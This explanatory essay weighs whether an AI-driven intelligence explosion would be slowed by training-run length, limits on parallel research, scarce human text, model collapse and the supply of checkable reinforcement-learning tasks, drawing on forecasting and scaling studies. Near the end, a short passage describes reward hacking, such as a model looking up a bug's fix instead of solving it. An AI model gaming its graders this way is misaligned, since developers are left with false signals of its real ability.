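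Emberson and Edelman repeated the calculation with newer figures. They assumed that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which correspond to continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30. The longest worthwhile run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent range of 6.1 to 14.2. If the trend in training time continues, the largest runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

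They left out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. The last row of the table, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, gives some reason to doubt that choice. A developer who adds chips still has to keep the algorithms chosen at the start, so growing budgets shorten the best run from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. The limit of 8.6 months may therefore be somewhat too high.

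If the trend has continued, the largest runs now take about seven months, though no published figures confirm this. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still cited Emberson and Edelman's work for their figure of three months or more. They acknowledged that nobody has direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back an explosion.

The 2022 argument also sets only an upper limit on the length of training runs, based on cost. To show that training would block an intelligence explosion, a sceptic needs a lower limit, which is the shortest run that could produce a better model.

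### The time between generations

Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months of research followed by a three-month training run. If AI systems make the research ten times as fast, that stage takes 0.9 months, and the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9.

| Speed of research | Research (months) | Training run (months) | Whole cycle (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 3× | 3 | 3 | 6 |
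| 10× | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 100× | 0.09 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Making research ten times faster makes the cycle only about three times as fast, and faster research alone cannot cut it below three months.

Companies can overlap the two stages by planning the next model while the current one trains. That could shorten the interval to three months even if research speed is limited. But a model could not help plan its immediate successor, so each model would come from research by AI systems two generations older, which weakens the feedback.

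A fixed training time limits how many generations of models can be trained, but not how much research is done during each run. In three months, researchers working ten times as fast as today's would do 30 months' worth of work, as long as none of it depended on the model still in training. The next generation could then be a much larger advance than usual. So a long training run mainly delays when better AI researchers start contributing. How much that slows an explosion depends on how much of the acceleration comes from each new model speeding up research on the next.

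### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Training runs could become shorter than three months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model on the same chips in half the time, but gives up the more capable model that a full-length run would have produced.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimated how much an intelligence explosion would slow if developers had to spend efficiency gains on shorter training runs. He measured acceleration by how many times software must double in efficiency before its rate of progress doubles. His central estimate was five, though he thought it could be as low as two or higher than ten. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer must also halve the length of the training run, which uses up one more doubling. This raises the central estimate to six, so acceleration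 takes about 20 per cent longer but still happens. The proportional delay is largest in the fastest scenarios. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the developer now needs two.

Chan and colleagues calculate a faster acceleration than Davidson's central case, because their values for the feedback equation imply that the rate of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Adding one doubling to that figure to account for shorter training runs delays tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 23.

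Davidson also built two simple simulations. Both begin just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI system that can do all AI research, with software improving about ten times as fast as it does now. In one simulation, better algorithms immediately make the AI researchers more productive. In the other, half of the compute goes to research and half to training the model continuously, and the AI researchers improve only as training accumulates. At first the new training adds little to the 100 days already completed. After 60 days, the model has had the equivalent of 1.6 times its original training.

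Each simulation ends when software becomes infinitely efficient, which is useful only as a way to compare how long they take.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the rate of progress | Without retraining (months) | Retraining, first run of 100 days (months) | Retraining, first run of 30 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

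Forethought estimates that retraining would make an intelligence explosion take about three times as long with 100-day training runs and about twice as long with 30-day runs. Some of that delay comes from giving research only half of the compute, rather than from waiting for training to finish. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its figures do not all agree. In the text, the AI is 100 times as productive after 200 days, but the accompanying table implies 13 times.

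The simulations show a much larger delay than 20 per cent because they assume that full automation arrives while runs are still long. The simpler analysis assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along as progress accelerated. In the data to mid-2025, runs were still getting longer, which is closer to the simulations' assumption. But developers had little reason to shorten them, since software was not yet improving much faster than before. The 2022 formula suggests that they would shorten them later. If chips stayed fixed and algorithms improved ten times as fast as the 3-fold annual rate, the longest worthwhile run would fall from 11 months to about 33 days.

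All this holds only if training can finish in less time. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips at once. A run with half the compute takes half as long only if the number of steps, or the time each step takes, also halves.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later built a fuller model of the period after full automation. They put the probability that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the probability for more than ten years at about 20 per cent. When they also modelled developers using part of their software progress to shorten training runs, they still broadly concluded that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might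 be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. They say that guesswork strongly influences these numbers.

### Improving one model repeatedly

A developer can avoid most of the wait by keeping the same pre-trained model and improving the rest of the system. Better prompts, better tools and running the model with less precise numbers all take effect almost at once, and further post-training doesn't require repeating the months of pre-training. Forethought's simulation without retraining is meant to model this kind of progress, so its shorter times show what might happen if such improvements were enough to sustain an explosion. Even if they weren't enough, they could make the AI researchers more productive while the next model was still in training.

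Ord doubts that the fastest feedback loops would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Feedback loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for a change to a model's scaffolding, to decades, for a new method of making chips. He argues that the fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding would probably make some gains and then stop improving, because the model inside stays the same.

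Recent history partly supports both views. The gain from reasoning models, estimated at tenfold, came largely from post-training. But that is only 3.3 doublings, while Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5. Nobody has shown that developers can repeat a tenfold gain several times on one pre-trained model.

An AI company could test how much the length of pre-training runs constrains progress. It could set aside one pre-trained model, have its best AI agents improve that model for a year by every method except pre-training, and measure the model's ability each month. If the gains shrank while the company's newly pre-trained models kept improving, run length would be a serious constraint. It would matter much less if the old model improved as quickly as the new ones.

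### Growth in separate rounds

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show that the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay in each round. Ord applies the same idea to AI and uses "generation time" to mean the time that one cycle of the feedback loop takes. New models arrive in steps, whereas the usual equations for an intelligence explosion treat progress as continuous, so that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next.

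This makes it much harder to obtain one famous prediction, that ability becomes infinite at a definite date. A continuous equation can give that result. If progress comes in steps, each step adds a finite amount, so infinitely many steps must finish before that date, and the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who wrote about such growth in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then work twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. If the rounds instead lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total would grow without limit, so infinitely many rounds could not finish by any date.

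Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Chan and colleagues' equation shows this with three-month rounds, if research continues while each model trains but the AI researchers become more productive only when a new model is ready.

| Months since full automation | Efficiency with continuous feedback | Efficiency with three-month rounds |
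|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 12 | 13× | 5.2× |
| 18 | 1,900× | 18× |
| 24 | no finite value | 109× |
| 27 | no finite value | 382× |

With continuous feedback, efficiency becomes infinite at about month 19. With three-month rounds, it stays finite, but the pace still reaches ten times its starting value at month 27, ten months later than in the original calculation. The round that ends in that month raises efficiency 3.5-fold. If nothing else runs short, three-month training runs delay this explosion but don't prevent it.

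Ord finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI systems shorten the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. He adds that AI research could be dangerously fast even without continuing acceleration. If AI made progress a steady ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

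Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a number on the limit. His reproduction number R plays the part of k in the reactor. It compares how strongly a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and the length of the cycle makes no difference to this. The length does affect the speed. However productive research becomes, the growth rate of such a gain cannot exceed

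ln R / τ

where τ is the time before an improvement in AI comes back as better research. If R is 1.5 and τ is six months, a gain can grow by at most half every six months. Halving τ allows it to grow 2.25-fold in the same period. Burtsev does not estimate either quantity for a real company.

The companies could supply τ, or something close to it, from their own records. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training with verifiable rewards. These figures would also show whether runs are getting shorter as AI systems take over research. Davidson's mild and more severe results differ mainly in whether this happens.

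### How much research can happen at once

Training is only one of the tasks that extra researchers cannot speed up. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that any research project can use only so many people or AI systems at a time. To double a robot factory's productivity, for example, engineers must find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Even an unlimited number of engineers could not finish this in ten minutes with today's tools.

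The feedback equation has no such limit. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 68 per cent faster, whether there were a hundred of them or a hundred million. According to the equation, the factory could meet its ten-minute deadline with enough researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

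Trammell replaces research effort with the smaller of two quantities, the total supply of research labour and equipment and the amount of it that a project can use at once. The second depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes accurate simulators that allow many tests at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

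Training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment much shorter. Adding researchers also has limits, because they must divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Copies of one model could do some of this far better than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large improvement when AI systems replace human researchers, though he doubts that it removes the limits. The copies also tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

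People who expect an explosion accept part of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) grants that a growing population of AI researchers might finish the easily divided tasks first, and that further progress would then have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. It still predicts dramatic progress in many fields that now depend on experiments, partly because AI researchers could learn more from existing data. Trammell himself expects automation to produce a technological explosion. He notes that each AI researcher could become more intelligent, which would speed up research without more of them working in parallel.

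History offers little help in choosing between his three possibilities. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers and equipment rather than ways to use them together, so the historical record seldom shows what happens when coordination is the limit. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The results would show when extra agents start duplicating each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can postpone that point. The experiment would test how well agents coordinate, but because speedrun attempts are so short, it would reveal little about research in which each result takes months.

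## The limited supply of human-written text

Pre-training needs text as well as chips and time, and larger runs need more text. Most of that text has come from the web, where people wrote it for other purposes. Automating AI research would not make people write faster.

### How much text a larger run needs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, based their advice to increase model size and text equally on over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the error in predicting text to

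L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants, and A is unrelated to algorithmic efficiency.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model leaves less compute for text. The error is smallest when N and D each grow with about the square root of compute. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter, which gives

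D = √(20C/6)

where C is training compute. By the team's estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters should have 1.27 × 10^26 operations of training on 21.2 trillion tokens. A model with 10 trillion parameters should have 1.30 × 10^28 operations and 216.2 trillion tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for about ten times as much text. Kaplan's earlier scaling law had called for only about 3.5 times as much.

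The team tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Other groups have since confirmed the rule, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for high-quality text.

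The formula also shows what a developer loses if compute grows but text does not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter follows if α and β are both about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A. With those values, model size and the amount of text each account for half of the avoidable error at that ratio.

| Change from the starting point | Error from model size | Error from limited text | Total avoidable error |
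|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 times the compute, 10 times the text | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 100 times the compute, same text | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited compute, same text | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without more text, a hundredfold increase in compute improves a model only about as much as an 18-fold increase would with enough text. Even unlimited compute would improve it no more than a 50-fold increase would with enough text. The formula describes models that see each token once, so it leaves out the gains from repeating text.

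Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the recommended ratio for the version with 8 billion parameters and about 10 times for the one with 70 billion. This "overtraining" uses up text sooner, but it also means that developers could train larger models without more text, since 15 trillion tokens would suit a model with 750 billion parameters at the recommended ratio. A company running millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would be reluctant to switch to larger models, because it could then run fewer researchers.

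### The stock of text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growing demand for text with the amount people have made public. Their first version forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*. Their June 2024 revision gave a later date, after developers had found ways to get more out of the text they had.

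The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which the team put at about 250 billion pages, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the team simulated the uncertainty in each figure, the median was 510 trillion. They made rougher estimates for other sources, converting images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens.

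| Source | Tokens (trillions) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not given |
| Video | 1,350 | not given |

Much of the indexed web is spam, duplication or fragments. Drawing on studies of filtering, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, and allowing for this raises the paper's estimate of the effective stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

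The team projected demand for text in two ways and weighted them equally. The first projection extended the growth in the training sets of about 80 language models, which was 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. The second used the compute likely to be available and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Together they imply that developers will train on the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A training run of that size would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the date would come a year earlier.

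The wide interval for the stock has a modest effect on the date, because at 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. New writing would not delay the date much either, since the team expected the indexed web to grow by 0 to 10 per cent a year.

Llama 3 came out in April 2024, so at the historical growth rate, training sets would reach 36 trillion tokens by April 2025 and about 86 trillion by April 2026. In April 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4. The trend therefore held for at least another year, although Qwen3's total includes text written by AI models and Llama 4's includes images and video.

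The evidence for 2026 is much weaker, because the leading companies do not usually publish the size of their training sets. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts frontier pre-training at hundreds of trillions of tokens, but only in passing and without a source. If that is right, the largest runs already use about as many tokens as the effective stock contains. But that total may include repeated passes and AI-written text, so it would not show that any company had used all the suitable human text. Even if a company had, progress would not have to stop, since many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning rather than from more text.

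### Why faster research does not produce more text

A shortage of text would slow AI progress whether humans or AIs did the research. It is a particular problem for recursive self-improvement because automation speeds up research but leaves the supply of human writing almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues include data in their model as a separate input to AI ability, alongside algorithms and training compute. If data becomes scarce enough, better algorithms improve ability less, which weakens the self-improvement loop.

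Developers could pay people to write more text, but not enough to keep up with the growth of training sets. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would come to about 88 trillion tokens, roughly enough for one training set of the size the trend implied for 2026.

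Every hundredfold increase in training compute calls for ten times as much text, so the amount needed depends on the kind of explosion. In a software-driven explosion, training compute rises only if better code gets more work out of each chip. The 20-fold improvement from this source since GPT-2 would call for about 4.5 times as much text. An explosion that also multiplies the number of chips needs far more. The quantity of text is therefore a weaker objection to the software-driven kind than to the slower kinds, though economic growth might supply some of the new data for those.

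Human writing of every kind is limited by what people know and can do. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems with superhuman abilities. A mathematician can write out worked solutions for an AI system that is worse at mathematics, but once the system is better than any mathematician, it would learn little from more of them. Faster research would bring it to that point sooner. Villalobos and colleagues think AI systems will probably have to learn from the real world, for example from the results of experiments, to go beyond human knowledge.

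### Whether better algorithms were really better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress came from better training data.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as the 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2's data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge adds that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories. The two companies use the money to pay doctors, scientists and other experts to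 write questions and show their reasoning.

He calls his case "theoretically just vibes", meaning it rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He also acknowledges some important algorithmic advances, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Still, he came to expect advanced AI slightly later because so much expert-made data is needed. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

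Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment of this kind, which used one publicly available training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Small models were trained on combinations of these, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

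The experiment supports Millidge, but several features limit how far the result extends. If the two gains were independent, their combined gain would be about 44-fold. The experimenters describe them as mostly independent, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The newer recipe therefore seems to have added much less than 3.7-fold on the 2025 data. The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because the tests contained little scientific, legal or programming material.

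The small scale may also exaggerate the importance of data. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from text of much more mixed quality. Many improvements to model design mainly made large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models cannot measure that benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the study behind the 8-month doubling time, part of which seems to count against Millidge's argument. That study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula to 231 models. It replaced the number of tokens with "effective data", which grows each year even if the number of tokens stays the same, and treated parameters the same way. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, greater data efficiency accounted for 16.8 per cent of the improvement, greater parameter efficiency for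 2.1 per cent, and increases in scale for the rest. If most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each token, as these figures suggest, text need not become a bottleneck.

But a developer who needs fewer tokens may have found a better way to learn from text or may just have better text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate these two explanations. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho called the split between data and parameters weak evidence, because its error ranges were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it. He now thinks most software progress may have come from better data, citing Millidge's argument. The 2024 figures therefore give little reason to expect that algorithms will make up for a shortage of text.

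The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because better learning methods would let models learn more from whatever text remains, while better selection helps less and less once developers have picked out the best of a finite stock. Most of the collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl.

Data progress may also be easier to automate than other research. Dwarkesh Podcast reports Ryan Greenblatt's comment that much of this work consists of trying different data and measuring the results, which AI researchers could do quickly. Ho adds that improvements in data may depend less on ever larger training runs than the change from LSTMs to Transformers did. If Millidge is right, the objection from scale-dependent algorithms is somewhat weaker and the objection from scarce data is somewhat stronger.

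### Getting more from human data

The simplest way to stretch a supply of text is to repeat it in training. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and others that found that repeating text, or adding computer code to the training set, could make up for losing up to 75 per cent of the text. That corresponds to about four passes over what is left. Each further pass helps less, and the study estimated that repetition could add at most the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed no more than five times, because reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient.

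Filtering can raise the value of each token. In one study, models did best when trained on only a tenth of the original web data, and using the rest had no apparent benefit over repeating that tenth. But a developer who filters strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. The forecast of 2028 already accounts for both filtering and repetition, so sceptics are right to object if someone counts them again as reasons to expect a later date.

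Private text would add to the supply. Social media platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could do so. Training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and probably bring legal challenges, much of the text is of low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it.

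Images and video would also extend the supply only briefly. Even on the generous assumption that each of their 1,650 trillion tokens is worth as much as a token of web text, they would increase the stock about fourfold, which would last another 1.6 years at the historical rate of growth. Scientific data could be far more plentiful, but nobody knows how much a language model would learn from most of it. One forecast put genomics alone at 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025.

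The most direct reply to the objection is to develop training methods that suit plentiful compute and scarce text. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues tried this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and penalised large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual to stop the models from merely memorising the text. They also combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They extrapolated that, with unlimited compute, the full method would need about a fifth as much text as their standard recipe to achieve the same result. A single model an eighth of the combined models' total size kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining them.

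The training set was about 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's. The team predicts that the gain will persist at larger scale, but this still needs testing. The method also uses more compute to make up for having less text. That is less of a problem in an intelligence explosion where AI systems help to build more chips, but in a software-driven one the extra training would compete for compute with experiments and with running the AI researchers.

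Even a fivefold saving would delay the shortage by less than two years if demand kept growing 2.4-fold a year. To remove the limit, data efficiency would have to keep improving about as fast as demand grows. Villalobos and colleagues think this is possible because the compute needed for a given result has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, partly through more efficient use of data. Ho's figures do not establish how large that part is.

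## Whether AI systems can produce their own training data

If people cannot write text quickly enough, AI systems might produce training data themselves. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on such synthetic data and on fast automatic checks of whether a model's attempts succeed.

A model's output contains mistakes as well as knowledge, and training on all of it would teach the next model both. A model can improve by learning from its own output only if something separates the good parts from the bad, so having reliable ways to check the output may matter more than the amount of text available.

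### Text written by models

In one method, a model writes new text or rewrites existing text, and the developer filters the output and trains on what remains. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a version that starts with a set of questions and verified answers, for example from people. In each round, the researchers generate a large bank of new questions and select a small number that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified labeller answers them, and the researchers train on all the verified data collected so far. They start every round from the same base model, so a model damaged in one round doesn't pass its weights to the next.

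When a question has a known answer, the developer can use rejection sampling, in which a model attempts the question several times and the developer keeps only the solutions that reach that answer. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems and makes 16 attempts at each, it will solve about 970 of them at least once. The known answers supply the missing information about which attempts succeeded. Some of the solutions kept may still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

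In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report using rejection sampling as one stage in building R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also used R1's reasoning to improve several smaller models. A strong model can therefore teach a weaker one, but an intelligence explosion also requires the best model to improve, and it has no stronger model to learn from.

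### Model collapse

Repeated training on unfiltered AI-written text can make models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this "model collapse". It occurs partly because each generation of models learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's output. If a topic appears in one document in a million and the sample contains 100,000 documents, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample leaves it out. The next model then can't learn the topic or pass it on. Rare material disappears first, and over many generations the output narrows towards a few common patterns. The network's limited size and the training method can introduce further errors.

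The team tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The model read each passage of 64 tokens and predicted the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset, and so on for several generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 when the team kept none of the original articles. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, quality fell only slightly. The models also trained for different lengths of time in the two experiments, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

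Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding each generation's output to the training data. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, while another group found that errors level off. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which synthetic data making up as little as 0.1 per cent of the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows.

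These results conflict partly because researchers use "collapse" for different outcomes. In Shumailov's experiment, models got worse with each generation, while in Dohmatob's result they stop getting better with more data. The second outcome could be acceptable to a company that only wanted to maintain its models, but a self-improvement loop requires models to keep getting better.

Filtering can restore improvement as well as prevent damage. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text, summarises work in which models trained on synthetic data again improve with scale when a verification signal is available. It also says the known remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has labels for it. An AI company meets at least one of these conditions for data it generates itself, but often none for text it collects from the web.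 Model collapse is therefore a strong objection to training on unfiltered output, but a much weaker one when the output is checked.

### Learning from checked attempts

The other main method is post-training with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic checks. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go in a similar way by 2017, playing only against itself, but the rules of a game provide a perfect check that takes almost no computation.

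Guo and colleagues applied the method to language in R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1. They started with a pre-trained model and gave it no human examples of how to reason. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, writing out its reasoning before its final answer. A program checked its mathematical answers against known ones and ran its code against test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. The model also received a reward for using the required format.

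The training program then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

a = (r − m)/s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward for the 16 attempts, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they differ. Training makes attempts more likely if their a is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how much one step can change the model. Without the format reward, the formula gives these values.

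| Correct attempts out of 16 | a for a correct attempt | a for a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success strongly influences the model. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its reasoning and tried alternative approaches.

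R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 1.6 passes through its questions, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions. That is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern pre-training set. But R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model, and Guo and colleagues credit such models with substantial unused potential for reasoning. Their result shows that a model can learn to reason better without human demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a model could do so without first training on human text.

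### Tasks as the scarce input

Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning depends more on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute than on large amounts of human labelling. Developers now buy tasks with checkable answers from a growing industry. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups in this industry and at AI companies for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026).

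A reinforcement learning environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a codebase or a copy of a shopping website. A task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program. The model might have to fix a bug so that the code passes its tests, or find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a copy of Airbnb.

Training tasks have to match the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts at a task. At a 2 per cent success rate, the model has only a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a 92 per cent chance in 128. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Faster progress would therefore use up tasks faster, although tasks that are impossible at first can become useful as the model improves.

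| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | about $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. By that estimate, training on a task usually costs more than buying it. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves. Training on them would cost a further $1.2 billion to $12 billion. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

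Money is therefore not the main limit on the supply of tasks. Interviewees had more trouble maintaining quality as they produced more. A faulty grader encourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a task secure against this. Training on a bad task also wastes compute.

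### Whether AI systems can build the tasks

If people have to design and check every task, the supply of tasks could limit an intelligence explosion just as the supply of text might. AI systems can already generate some kinds of task more easily than they can solve them. For example, a system could put a bug into a working program and use the program's existing tests to grade attempts to fix it. But training on thousands of similar bugs would mainly teach a model to fix that kind of bug, whereas interviewees wanted tasks that vary in difficulty and build on common skills.

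Little in the interviews suggests that AI systems can yet take over the work without close supervision. One researcher complained that people commonly use AI to make copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful. Another asked how a company could be sure its contractors were not having language models do their work. Both comments concern poorly supervised use of AI, so they are weaker evidence of what a company could achieve with its best models and a large testing budget. Barber and Denain expect the industry to look quite different within a year.

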